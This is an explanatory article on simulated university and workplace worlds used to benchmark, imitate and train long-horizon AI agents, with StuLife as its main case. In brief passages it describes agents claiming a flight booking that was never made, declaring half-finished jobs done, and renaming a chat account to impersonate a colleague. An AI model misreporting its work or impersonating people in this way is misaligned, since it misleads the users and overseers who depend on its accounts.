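# Simulated campus and office worlds as tests of long-horizon AI agents

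## What a simulated campus or office is, and what it is for

A simulated campus or office is a computer program that stands in for a university or a workplace. Researchers put an AI agent inside it and record how the agent registers for courses, reserves rooms, answers email or runs a business. The agent is a language model that calls a function, reads the result, and calls another until the task ends. The world persists from one task to the next, so a course the agent registers for in the first week is still on its timetable in the tenth, and a room it has reserved is no longer free. Some researchers build these worlds to measure what agents can do. Others build them to imitate people or to produce records of experience that agents can learn from, and behaviour that counts as success for one purpose may count as failure for another.

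### Booking a library seat

*Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (Cai, Hao et al., 2025) introduced StuLife, a simulated university term of 1,284 tasks, 151 of which concern the campus libraries. In a typical library task, the agent receives a short text in the voice of the student it plays. It is half past ten, the dormitory is too noisy, and the student wants a quiet seat for the next four hours, near a power socket and books on a certain subject. The text doesn't name a library, but the designers put the books on each subject in exactly one, so the agent has to look up the subject before it can query the free seats in the right building and reserve one that fits.

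The agent does all of this by writing text. A *tool* is a function that the agent calls by writing a line in a fixed format, such as `data_system.list_books_by_category(category="Computer Science")`. StuLife accepts one such call per reply. The text that the call returns is an *observation*. The *state* is everything true on the campus at that moment, including where the agent is, which seats are free, what is on its calendar, which courses it has registered for and which emails it has sent. The agent sees only the announcements it receives and the results of its calls, never the whole state.

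A language model only generates text, so a separate program, the *harness*, puts the instructions and the list of tools into the prompt, picks the tool call out of the reply, runs it and feeds the result back. Many harnesses also store notes or retry failed calls. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, distinguishes the agent from the harness because the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A score therefore measures the agent and harness together.

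When the agent reports that it has finished the library task, another program compares the state of the campus with the *ground truth*, the outcome the designers defined as correct. The agent's own account of its work does not affect the result. Anthropic, the AI developer, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

### The formal model

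Researchers usually describe such a world as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, whatever path led there. "Partially observable" means that the agent gets glimpses of the state and has to infer the rest. Cai and colleagues write the environment as a list of eight parts:

$$\mathcal{E} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{G}, T, R, \Omega, O, \gamma)$$

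| Part | Formal meaning | On the campus |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | All possible states | Every combination of agent location, reservations, calendars, course registrations and sent mail |
| $\mathcal{A}$ | All possible actions | Tool calls, and the letters that answer multiple-choice questions |
| $\mathcal{G}$ | All possible goals | For example, a quiet seat with a socket in the library that holds the right books |
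| $T(s' \mid s, a)$ | The probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$ | The rules of the campus, which are deterministic: the same booking call in the same state has the same effect |
| $R(s, a, g)$ | How well action $a$ in state $s$ serves goal $g$, as a number or as written feedback | The check on whether the agent holds the right seat |
| $\Omega$ | All possible observations | Every text that a tool or a campus announcement can produce |
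| $O(o' \mid s', a)$ | The probability of each observation $o'$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$ | What a tool reveals: a seat query returns free seats and nothing about the agent's calendar |
| $\gamma$ | A discount, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less | Little used: the objective that Cai and colleagues set for a lifelong agent adds up all rewards at full weight |

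A single task is then a triple $\langle \mathcal{E}, o_0, g \rangle$: an environment, a first observation and a goal.

Partial observability causes much of the difficulty. At the start of some StuLife tasks, the agent sees little more than the time, such as 8 a.m. It sees the same thing whether or not a lecture is about to start, so it has to remember its timetable or look it up. The textbook method is to assign a probability to every possible state of the world and update these probabilities after each observation. A language-model agent normally keeps no such probabilities and has only the text in its prompt and whatever it has stored elsewhere. Cai and colleagues therefore write the choice of action as $a_t = \pi(o_t; \mathcal{K})$, where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $o_t$ is the latest observation and $\mathcal{K}$ is the agent's knowledge, which consists of memories and skills.

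In their definitions, $\mathcal{K}$ is also what passes from one task to the next, while each task has its own environment. Under these formulas, a reservation made on Tuesday need not still exist on Thursday. The software provides that continuity by keeping one campus running through the whole term.

### Why the world has to last

Many tests of language models pose a question and grade the reply. The office worlds of 2024 gave agents applications to use, but each task was still independent of the others. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes two of these worlds. AppWorld offers nine everyday applications through 457 programming interfaces, with 750 tasks drawn from the digital lives of about 100 fictitious users. OfficeBench has 300 tasks, each of which involves one to three programs such as a word processor, a spreadsheet editor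 or an email client. Tasks like these test whether an agent can find a file and send it to the right person, but not whether an agent that reserves a seat for Thursday turns up that day. StuLife tests this by deducting points for a seat that the agent books and never uses.

Chen and colleagues list failures that single-step tests miss: an agent loses track of an earlier decision, declares a half-finished job done, or drifts from its goal. In *MiniCorp*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026) find that most workplace benchmarks have gained realism by shortening the work, to the point where they simulate a task rather than a company.

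Failures are harder to interpret in a simulated world that persists from one task to the next. In StuLife, an agent that bungles its application to a student club fails every later task connected with that club, however well it performs them, so many failures may result from one bad email. Isolated tasks give weaker evidence about sustained work, but their results are more or less independent.

Simulation has several advantages over testing an agent at a real university for a term, though some are smaller than they look. A real term happens only once, while a deterministic simulated campus can start every model from the same position under the same rules. But models usually generate text with some randomness, so a single run isn't conclusive even in a repeatable world.

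Designers of a simulated world can also know the correct answers in advance. In a library task, for example, they know which seat is right because they placed the seats themselves. This works much less well for management tasks because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, business decisions rarely have one correct action, and their consequences may take months or years to appear. Designers can still score an agent by the simulated company's profits, but the score is only as reliable as the simulation of the market.

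Avoiding cost and harm matters most when the alternative to a simulation is a study of real people. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulties of studying human learners, including informed consent, privacy, participants who drop out, and the expense of running a trial at many sites. Records of real office life are expensive too. Zeng and colleagues cite a bankruptcy auction that Google won by offering $10 million for Spirit Airlines' internal emails, messages and spreadsheets. Mistakes made in a simulation also don't affect real people. For example, StuLife's email tool writes to a log, so a muddled message never reaches a real professor.

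### Testing, imitating and training

Papers describe systems with different purposes as simulated students or simulated schools, which makes the purposes easy to confuse. Suppose a simulated student gets an exam question wrong. If the system tests an agent's ability, the agent loses a mark. If it imitates a struggling pupil, the wrong answer may be what the researchers hoped for. If it collects training experience, the attempt is material to discard or learn from.

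StuLife grades an agent playing a student on its ability, not on whether it behaves like a student. AI-Agent School, described in *Evolution in Simulation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has a similar setting but tests whether its agents behave like teachers and students. Ten teacher agents and forty student agents spend five simulated days in a school of 25 areas, including classrooms, laboratories and sports fields. The reference for correct behaviour is a script of the five days' actions and dialogue. A language model drafted most of it, the researchers took the classroom teaching from real lessons, and education experts then revised and reordered the whole script.

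Jin and colleagues scored the agents by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. With GPT-4o and the full memory system, the score rose from 0.11 after 5% of the simulated period to 0.21 after 15%. Nine education experts also compared answers without knowing where they came from and voted for the most realistic. Neither measure assesses how well anyone in the school performed. The overlap score also measures realism only indirectly, because it rewards similarity to a script that a model largely wrote.

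*AgentSchool* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to simulate the process behind the behaviour. Each student agent has an explicit map of what it knows and a list of its misconceptions, and lessons change both. Ye and colleagues call the system a "wind tunnel" for education because they want to try out teaching methods in simulation first, since a bad method may do real children lasting harm and a semester-long trial is slow. Their formal model resembles the POMDP above in that agents act on partial observations and the world moves to a new state. However, many agents act at once, and there is no goal or reward because the agents are meant to imitate students rather than complete a task.

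Ye and colleagues separate three standards for a valid simulation of a school: the dialogue sounds like a classroom, the process that produces it matches what is known about learning, and the simulator supports sound conclusions about schools that do not yet exist. A role-play can meet the first standard and fail the other two. A simulator tuned only to reproduce present-day classrooms may even penalise the reforms its builders want to study. In AgentSchool's own lesson experiment, across five language models, the structured students produced more varied patterns of mastery and misconception than a baseline simulator did. This result is modest because the experiment does not show whether real pupils vary in the same way. Ye and colleagues present the policy uses as future extensions.

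Yuan and colleagues identify a deeper obstacle, which they call the *competence paradox*. Developers train language models to be broadly capable, and a model does not unlearn algebra when a prompt tells it to play a twelve-year-old. It may instead reason like an expert and then insert an error. For example, some pupils add fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators. A valid simulation of such a pupil should make that mistake in every such sum, however the question is worded, and otherwise work at the level of ability the researchers assumed.

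They also argue that two "simulated students" may not be comparable. One system may aim to reproduce the spread of errors in short mathematics answers, while another may aim to reproduce how a learner improves and seeks help over a long conversation, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other. They therefore ask researchers to declare what the simulated learner knows, on a scale from E0 to E4. At E0 the designers specify nothing. At E1 the learner's knowledge is fixed, at E2 it follows the curriculum, at E3 explicit misconceptions drive the errors, and at E4 data from real learners determine how the simulated learner changes. AgentSchool seems closest to E3. StuLife's student would be at E0, which would be a defect if somebody read StuLife's results as findings about students, but is not one in a test of ability.

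MiniCorp's designers built their simulated company to train agents. Agents in standing roles run an online shop, while simulated customers, suppliers and competitors respond to them and keep trading even when the firm does nothing. Zeng and colleagues can save the simulation's state at any moment and replay it with a different decision, for example to compare what follows from cutting a price with what follows from leaving it alone. A company archive such as Spirit Airlines' contains only the decisions that people made. Agents may, however, learn patterns that hold in the simulator but not in real markets, a risk Zeng and colleagues call "simulator overfitting". They try to reduce it by comparing the simulated market's responses with patterns from empirical studies.

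A simulated world can be used to train agents as well as test them, and StuLife has been used for both. Cai and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempt each task eight times, then trained it further on only the successful attempts. Its success rate across the benchmark rose from 6.71% to 8.63%. Because the model was trained and tested on the same campus, the experiment does not show whether it became better at planning in general or more familiar with that campus.

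### From a town to a workplace

Zeng and colleagues trace the current systems back to Smallville, a town of 25 agents that Stanford researchers built in 2023. To imitate town life, the researchers gave the agents memories and plans, then watched news spread among them without a script. The office worlds of 2024 used the same elements to test agents. TheAgentCompany, for example, placed an agent in a software company with working internal websites and simulated colleagues. The two simulated schools, StuLife for testing and AI-Agent School for imitation, followed in 2025.

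The simulated workplaces of 2026 run longer and leave more for the agent to decide. In MerchantBench, an agent runs a business and is scored on its final net worth, while EnterpriseArena tests whether a company survives 132 simulated months. *CORPGEN* (2026) puts "digital employees" into simulated organisations, and *AutoBuddy* (2026) evaluates always-on office agents on both discovering tasks and carrying them out. Researchers have also begun to automate the construction of simulated environments. *ToolSpace* (2026) covers generating tool-based environments for long-horizon agents at scale, whereas StuLife's campus was built individually.

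## How a persistent simulated world is built

StuLife stores its persistent state, the facts that carry over from one task to the next, in a single Python object that lasts for the whole run and isn't reset between tasks. The object is called `CampusEnvironment` in the project's code repository, ECNU-ICALK's *Building a Self-Evolving Agent via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning*. Every tool call reads or changes it. But in the standard test, the language model starts each task with no record of the earlier ones, so a booking can remain in the simulated world after the agent has lost all record of it.

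The designers have to know the correct outcome of each task, even after the agent has been changing the world through hundreds of earlier ones. This is harder than storing the world's facts. Cai and colleagues keep the outcomes known by giving the campus deterministic rules and building many of its puzzles backwards from their answers.

### The parts of the campus

The agent learns the time only from announcements. At the start of a task, it may read that today is the Saturday of the second week, or that it is now 8 a.m. It has no tool for checking the time or advancing the clock. Time therefore seems to pass between tasks and not during them, so an agent that makes forty unnecessary tool calls on the way to a lecture would not be late.

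An agent moves around the campus using two systems, a map and a geography system. The map is read-only. The agent uses it to look up a building's identifier, list what is inside and find the best path between two buildings. The geography system records where the agent is. To move, the agent first requests a path, for example from building B083 to building B001, and then passes the whole result to `geography.walk_to`. Requesting a path does not move the agent by itself. At the start of each simulated day, the system returns the agent to a default location such as its dormitory.

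The map tool finds the shortest route for the agent using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the path with the lowest total weight through a network. To account for conditions such as shelter from the weather, good lighting or few people, the tool adds penalties to unsuitable paths. A navigation task therefore tests whether the agent picks the right stops and conditions out of a conversational message and copies the result correctly into the next call.

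The agent has three levels of calendar permission. It can create, read, change and delete entries in its own calendar. It can only add entries to a club's calendar, so a mistaken entry is permanent. It can see when an advisor is busy or free but can't change anything in the advisor's calendar.

Campus information is stored either as a hierarchy or as a flat list. The textbooks and the student handbook have four levels: book, chapter, section and article. To read about breadth-first search in the computing textbook, the agent opens the chapter on search, then the section on uninformed search, then the article. Clubs and advisors are in flat lists, which the agent can query by category or by name. The library catalogue is searched with a separate tool and does not contain the assigned textbooks.

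The email system has a function for sending email but none for receiving it. The other two systems, course registration and room reservation, contain most of the designed puzzles.

Which of these tools the agent can use depends on the task. In lessons on university regulations, it can use only the handbook, the textbooks and the tool for browsing them. In a club task, it can also use the calendar, email, reservations and the map.

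### The world and the task controller

`CampusEnvironment` contains the rules of the campus but, according to ECNU-ICALK, no task-specific logic. A second program, `CampusTask`, is the controller. It loads the task descriptions, shows each one to the agent along with the current time, runs the agent's tool calls on the campus and returns the results. When the agent calls `finish()`, `CampusTask` makes the final check against the ground truth.

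ECNU-ICALK illustrates the division with a task that starts at 14:00 on Monday of the first week. The controller announces the time. An agent that checks its calendar finds a study session at the library. The agent then looks up its own location, sees that it is somewhere else, requests a route and walks to the library. The campus records the new location. The controller may require the agent to be at the library before it accepts the task as complete, but walking works the same way in every task.

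This division lets designers add a task or correct a faulty answer key without reprogramming the campus. They can also reuse the campus for another purpose, such as collecting training data, by replacing only the controller.

### Three steps from a map to a task

Cai and colleagues generated StuLife's content in three steps, using ordinary programs and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The route-finding tasks are the clearest example of these steps.

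The first step produced the background and the status of each task. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the campus, including the map, building layouts, handbook, course catalogue, and staff and club profiles. Scripts then set the details of each task. In a sample that Cai and colleagues include with their prompts, the student has to take a fully covered, uncrowded route from the Grand Central Library to the Innovation Hub, passing the Student Union and then the Engineering Building.

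In the second step, the model turns these details into an instruction, written in the voice of an older student who offers a newcomer a "quick challenge" to help them learn the campus. The prompt specifies the start, the end and the conditions, so the model supplies only the wording.

The third step produces the solution. For a route, a Python script runs the same path-finding algorithm that the agent will have and writes out the correct sequence of actions, so the model that wrote the friendly message does not decide which route is right.

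The controller compares emails with the ground truth word for word, so a small mistake by the model in an address could make an instruction disagree with the ground truth. To prevent this, the model leaves placeholders for the recipient, subject and body when it writes an instruction that involves an email, and a program later fills them in with standard text.

| Part of StuLife | Written by a language model | Produced by code |
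|---|---|---|
| The campus | Map data, buildings, handbook, course catalogue, clubs, advisors and library holdings | The effect of each tool on the state |
| Everyday tasks | The wording of the instruction | Routes, dates, dependencies between tasks and correct actions |
| Emails within tasks | The sentence that asks for the email | Recipient, subject and body |
| Lessons and exams | Lectures, questions, correct answers and wrong options | None of the content; people check the results |
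| Responses during a run | Nothing | Everything |

Lessons and exams are the exception to this division of labour, since no script can compute the answer to a question about a lecture. They also raise a problem that routes do not, because a language model has probably already read a great deal about computing and academic integrity and could answer ordinary questions without attending anything. Cai and colleagues therefore had a model combine a rule from the course material with an invented, deliberately absurd one.

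One example in the prompts concerns a company's data policy. A document is "Archivable" if its status is "Finalized" and its access level is "Public"; otherwise it "Requires Review". The invented rule, the "Document Provenance Chromatic Protocol", changes the status of any document whose project name contains a primary colour to "Under Embargo". The question describes a finalized, public document from Project Bluefin. The policy alone would make it archivable, but the protocol changes its status because "Bluefin" contains "blue". The correct answer is therefore "Requires Review", which cannot be worked out from general knowledge.

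A model then tries to solve each question step by step and reports any gap or ambiguity. Another model call repairs the flaw, and these two steps repeat until the question has a single answer or the number of attempts reaches a limit. After that, a model writes the lecture that introduces the invented rule and three wrong options, each matching a predictable reasoning error. A fresh copy of a model solves the finished question without seeing the answer, and people review the questions that pass.

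Cai and colleagues also checked whether a model could answer the questions when given only the key points of the lectures, and they revised by hand any question it did not answer consistently. If an agent later fails one of these questions, the cause is therefore more likely to be lost information than a question that is too hard. The checks are weaker evidence that a question is unambiguous to a human reader, because models may share the same misreading, so that part of the quality control depends on the human reviewers.

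### Registering for courses, with the answer fixed first

At registration, the agent adds courses to a draft timetable, gives each course a priority pass and submits the whole draft at once. Every course has a popularity between 0 and 100, which stands for the competition for places. If $h$ is a course's popularity, the passes work as follows:

- An S-Pass secures a place at any $h$.
- An A-Pass secures a place if $h < 95$.
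- A B-Pass secures a place if $h < 85$, and the student has as many of these as needed.

Suppose a student has one S-Pass and one A-Pass and must take three courses. The popularity figures in this example are made up, but the rules are StuLife's.

| Course | Popularity | Passes that secure a place |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | 97 | S |
| Machine Learning | 88 | S or A |
| Introduction to Programming | 60 | S, A or B |

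Only the S-Pass works for Advanced AI. Once it is used there, Machine Learning needs the A-Pass, because 88 is too high for a B-Pass. Introduction to Programming gets a B-Pass. Of the 13 ways to give every course a pass, only this one secures all three places.

Whether only one way works depends on the numbers. If Machine Learning had a popularity of 80, a B-Pass would be enough for it, and the student could use the A-Pass on either of the two easier courses or on neither. Three of the 13 ways would then work, and a program that accepted only one of them would mark correct timetables as wrong.

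Cai and colleagues prevent this by starting from the intended timetable. To make the agent use an S-Pass on a course, they set the course's popularity to 95 or more. To make it use an A-Pass, they choose a value from 85 to 94. They also adjust the courses outside that timetable. If Data Mining satisfied the same degree requirement as Machine Learning and also fit the student's week, there would be two valid timetables. Setting the popularity of Data Mining to 96 removes the second, since only an S-Pass would secure a place and the agent has already used its S-Pass on Advanced AI.

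The puzzle continues into a second semester with stricter rules. In the first semester, the student needs eight courses, at least six of them compulsory, and receives two A-Passes for compulsory courses. In the second, the student plans seven courses, at least five compulsory, and receives one such A-Pass. The timetable and any unused passes carry over.

Between these stages the popularity figures change, and a character such as a roommate or an academic counsellor comments on the news. Scripts set the figures, rather than competition for places among simulated students. DeepSeek-R1 then writes a story that must justify, in a tentative tone, every course the agent should add or drop and every pass it should reassign. A roommate might remark that a course no longer seems so popular and wonder whether it still needs such a strong pass. In the answer key, this remark counts as an instruction.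 An agent can therefore reach the right timetable by following the advice closely, without solving the allocation problem, so a correct timetable is only modest evidence of strategic planning.

Because StuLife's world is persistent, agents with different timetables would face different lectures for the rest of the run, and their scores would not be comparable. The last registration task therefore has the student join an "Excellent Student Program", which leads every agent that has performed correctly to the same final timetable. As a result, course choices cannot lead two successful students into different terms.

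### Free rooms generated around the correct one

Room reservations take the same approach further, because the system generates the list of free rooms only when the agent asks for it. If the agent queries a location that matters to its current task, the system looks up the correct answer and adds other options to the list. The correct option meets every requirement, and each of the others fails at least one.

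If a student wants a quiet seat near a socket for four hours, such a list might contain a quiet seat without a socket, a discussion-area seat with a socket, and one quiet seat with a socket. The agent has to notice that "I'll need to plug in my laptop" is a requirement, but it never has to choose between two good seats or decide what to do when none is suitable.

This design weakens the separation between the world and the controller. The campus is supposed to contain no task-specific logic, yet its list of free seats depends on the current task and its answer. The design also limits what an agent can gain by planning ahead. When a query is not central to the task, Cai and colleagues' system generates availability at random around existing bookings, which are the only part sure to persist. An agent that checks Thursday's seats on Monday may therefore see a random list unrelated to the one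 it gets on Thursday.

The random lists also conflict with Cai and colleagues' statement that they excluded randomness from the campus mechanics so that the same actions always have the same results. The two would be consistent if the random-number generator started from the same value in every run. Otherwise, two runs with the same actions could differ in these side queries, though probably not in the rooms that count towards a task.

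### When a language model runs the world

A language model generated StuLife's campus before the test, and code runs it during the test. In other simulations, a model also runs the world. When the agent calls a tool, a second model reads the call and writes a reply that looks like the tool's output, so nobody has to program the tool. In some of these simulations, the second model also updates a record of the state.

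The main appeal of simulating an environment with a model is that it takes less work than building one by hand. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) describes hand-built environments as laborious to make and easily broken, and replaces them with a model that simulates their feedback without access to the real data or software. Open models trained this way scored higher than GPT-4o on $\tau^2$-Bench, a test of conversational agents that use tools, and came close to o4-mini. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), a free model with 8 billion parameters plays both the tools and the user. The paper argues that agents can learn even from inaccurate replies, and gives the example of a weather tool. If the tool reports light rain in Seattle on a dry day, the agent can still learn to choose the right tool, enter the right city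 and date, and give an answer that matches the reply.

That argument works for a weather report because asking about the weather does not change it, but a reservation has to change the record. If the model replies that it has booked a room but leaves the room free in its record, the answer to the next query will contradict the booking. Any check on the final state will then fail the agent, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

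In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how often such errors occur. They let an agent use small environments that run on code, such as a system for managing investment funds, and recorded what each tool call returned and changed. From these records they selected 400 calls in 167 environments. For each call, they gave a model the environment's complete state before the call, the call itself and the tool's source code. The model had to predict the tool's reply and list every change to the state. They then compared these predictions with the recorded results. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

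When a call should have left the state alone, the models predicted the resulting state exactly in 99% to 100% of cases. When it should have changed something, they did so in only 10% to 23%. Switching on the models' step-by-step reasoning moved that range to between 19% and 25%. Liu and colleagues also built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes:

| Changes that the call should make | Exactly correct states, from the worst to the best of seven models |
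|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 4 | 11–19% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 6 | 3–9% |
| 7 | 6–24% |
| 8 to 12 | 0–10% |

The decline is uneven, partly because the number of changes is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar makes ten changes, but they all follow one template, and models often get such calls right. Checking a one-time password makes only five changes, but they affect three different records, and all seven models failed that example.

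Six of the seven still gave exactly the right reply to the password check. A correct reply with a wrong record behind it is the most troublesome combination for anyone who runs a simulated world, because the agent has no reason to suspect the error. On calls that should have made three or more changes, four of the models replied correctly in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the state wrong.

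Models also applied rules that did not exist. One call submitted three wildlife observations, which the code accepted. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Three other models rejected them because of supposedly invalid latitudes such as 38.75, which is valid. In a persistent world, an agent whose call was rejected this way would have to continue without the record it had correctly tried to create.

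The scoring is strict, and some of the failures are unfair to the models. A state counts as wrong if a single field differs, even if the model could not have known its value. In the password example, one model identified all five fields but gave a time about 34 seconds off the computer's clock. Such unknowable fields appear in 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes, so they cannot explain most of the failures. GPT-5.4 got 19% of those calls right, and would reach only about 42% even if every failure involving such a field were counted as a success.

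The test is in one respect easier than running a world from the conversation alone, because Liu and colleagues supplied the correct state before every call. Without that, a model has to work out the state from everything that has happened so far, including its own mistakes. The best rate in the table for a call with one change is 81%. If errors were independent and nothing corrected them, the chance of a correct state after 20 such calls would be roughly $0.81^{20}$, or about 1.5%. Newer models may do better, but even at 99% per call, the chance of a correct state after 100 calls would be only 37%.

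Training a model specifically for the task has helped only a little. Liu and colleagues' trained model, which has 4 billion parameters, predicted 45.3% of all states correctly, against 42.3% for the best of the seven large models. These totals include the 100 calls that should change nothing, on which nearly every model succeeds. On calls with five changes, the trained model was right 2% of the time.

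Some designers mix the two approaches. In *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), some simulated tools run on fixed rules and others on language models. *CompoWorld* (2026) uses a model to generate the replies and state changes of selected tools. Its developers checked samples by hand and otherwise judged the environments by whether agents improved after training in them, which they acknowledge does not prove each environment accurate. That standard is reasonable for training, where some wrong replies may do little harm as long as most are useful. A test needs a stricter standard because a single wrong record can turn a correct action into a failure, and in a persistent world the error may affect many later tasks. Code is therefore the better choice for handling the state of a long test, though a model can still supply text that doesn't change the state, such as a simulated colleague's conversation.

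### What fixed rules and single answers gain and remove

Deterministic rules give every agent the same conditions and let researchers replay a run to find the call where it went wrong. Because every task has a single correct answer, a program can mark it without a human or language-model judge, which would add its own errors.

Giving each task a single correct answer requires the designers to rule out every alternative. If they overlook a second valid timetable, an agent that finds it fails the task, and the score alone does not distinguish this from a real mistake. It also removes a large part of ordinary planning. Students often have to choose between a quiet seat without a socket and a noisy one with a socket, ask a friend which matters more, or give up and stay at home. In StuLife's reservation tasks, one option always meets every requirement, so an agent can succeed by eliminating the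 others.

Deterministic rules also remove chance. Cai and colleagues include some rejections among the student's applications to advisors to represent uncertainty, but they decided in advance which applications would be rejected. The agent cannot improve its odds by writing to more advisors or choosing a less popular one. The rules also do not change without warning during the run, as they might at a real university.

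Cai and colleagues plan to address some of this in later versions, with regulations that change while the agent is working and outcomes that depend partly on chance. Designers can still make runs repeatable by recording and reusing the starting value of the random-number generator. Even so, an agent could succeed or fail by chance, so researchers would have to run each model through many versions of the same term to separate luck from ability.

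## What makes a sequence of tasks long-horizon

StuLife covers a university term and lists 1,284 tasks, but most of the models tested on it averaged only 9 to 17 turns per task. A turn is one reply from the agent, usually a tool call, and the simulated campus's response to it. Whether StuLife is a long-horizon test depends on the meaning of "horizon", a word researchers use in at least five ways.

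| Meaning of "horizon" | In StuLife |
|---|---|
| Number of actions | Roughly ten turns per task |
| Number of tasks | 1,284 |
| Simulated time | One academic term |
| Time a person would need | Probably minutes for a typical task, such as reserving a library seat |
| Dependence of later success on earlier actions | Strong within some groups of tasks, such as those for one club, and weak between most others |

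### How the five meanings come apart

The number of actions depends on the agent as well as the task. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, averaged 45 turns per task in StuLife and succeeded at only 2% of the tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the required horizon, the number of operations a task needs, from the realized horizon, the number an agent carries out. Repeated failures can lead an agent to carry out eighty operations on a task that needs twenty.

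StuLife's published figures are realized horizons, meaning the number of turns agents actually took. Cai and colleagues define them as average turns per successful task, but the totals match an average over all 1,284 tasks, including failures. For example, Llama-3.1-8B has an average of 36 turns for everyday campus tasks, although it completed none of them.

The number of tasks is also unclear. The success rates of all 14 model configurations correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 939 (GPT-5's 12.35%, for example, is 116 out of 939), so more than a quarter of the listed tasks apparently don't count separately towards the success rate.

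Simulated time can pass without any work. In one of StuLife's sample tasks, a professor asks in week 2 for a room in week 13, and the agent never has to wait out the eleven weeks in between. Conversely, a run can involve a lot of work even when each decision is simple. Wang and colleagues give the example of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business whose runs exceed 20 million tokens.

A widely used measure of agents, which Chen and colleagues call "autonomy time", is the length of task an agent can complete at a fixed reliability such as 50%, measured by the time a person would need. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019. A simulated term can't be converted into this measure. The student's four hours in the library add four hours to the simulated term, but the agent only has to reserve the seat and go there.

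Researchers disagree about what makes a task long-horizon. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. Wang and colleagues argue that no single step count defines a long task. They call a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from errors over repeated interactions.

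One example shows why the difference matters. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Those two early mistakes were the only actions that changed anything outside the agent, and they caused most of the run's length of 98 actions and 22 minutes.

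Dependence between tasks is the better definition for a persistent world, because designers can add any number of unrelated tasks without making it harder for an agent to keep performing well. It is also the hardest of the five to measure, because researchers have to change an early action and observe what happens later, rather than just count tasks.

### The arithmetic of compounding error

Small error rates add up over a long chain of actions, just as they do when a model keeps a simulated world's records. Suppose a job has $N$ necessary steps and an agent gets each one right with probability $p$. If errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, the chance of completing the job is

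$$P(\text{success}) = p^N.$$

If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step, independent of the others, its chance of completing 100 steps in a row is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so it fails nearly two times in three. Its chance of success drops below half at the 69th step.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
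| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The same formula also gives a reason for optimism. Solving it for the length $H$ at which an agent succeeds with probability $s$ gives

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With $s = 0.5$, raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% extends $H$ from 69 steps to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues from this relationship that small gains in step accuracy, which look unimpressive on short tests, can let a model finish much longer tasks.

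The formula applies only when every step must succeed, which is not the case for StuLife's 1,284 tasks. An agent that is 99% reliable on each turn would complete a ten-turn task about 90% of the time. If the tasks were independent and each took ten turns, its expected average would be about 90% whether the term contained 100 tasks or 1,284. Extra tasks would only make the estimate more precise.

Compounding slips also don't explain StuLife's low scores well. GPT-5 averaged 12.7 turns per task, so if compounding slips caused its 12% success rate, it would have to be only about 85% reliable per turn. A single omission can explain many of the failures more simply. Cai and colleagues report that agents often don't check their schedule when a class is due to start, and accuracy in later turns can't make up for that.

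### When errors are correlated or repaired

If average reliability per step stays the same, correlation between errors raises an agent's chance of completing a long task without a mistake. An agent with 99% reliability per step and independent errors has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. If half of its runs instead have 100% reliability per step and the other half 98%, the average is still 99%, but the chance rises to about 57% because the errors are concentrated in half of the runs.

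*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested the formula on 23,392 attempts by ten models at tasks of four lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts $0.758^4$, or 33%, but the model completed 22.2%. The paper attributes this gap to positively correlated errors, since an agent that makes a wrong call tends to persist in it.

That explanation is incomplete. If the long task were just four short ones in a row, correlation between them would raise the chance of completing all four, so a result below 33% means that later parts go worse even when the earlier ones have apparently gone well. This could happen because the prompt has grown, because longer tasks contain harder steps, or because a mistake too small to fail a short task causes damage later.

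The results for all ten models together are also more encouraging than the example. Their average fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, where the same calculation predicts about 34%. It then rose slightly to 52.1% on the longest tasks. The data therefore don't support a general rule that reliability falls faster than the formula predicts.

Repair changes the arithmetic more predictably. If an agent repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors before they do harm, the chance of success becomes

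$$\left(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\right)^N.$$

*ReflectPO* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B corrected its own errors on two tests of multi-turn tool use, with GPT-5.6 Terra judging the errors. Qwen3-8B recovered from 18.74% of its erroneous steps, and it corrected every error in 14.19% of the runs that contained any. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 100 steps 37% of the time without recovery, and 44% of the time if it recovered from 18.74% of its errors. If it repaired nine errors in ten, it would succeed 90% of the time.

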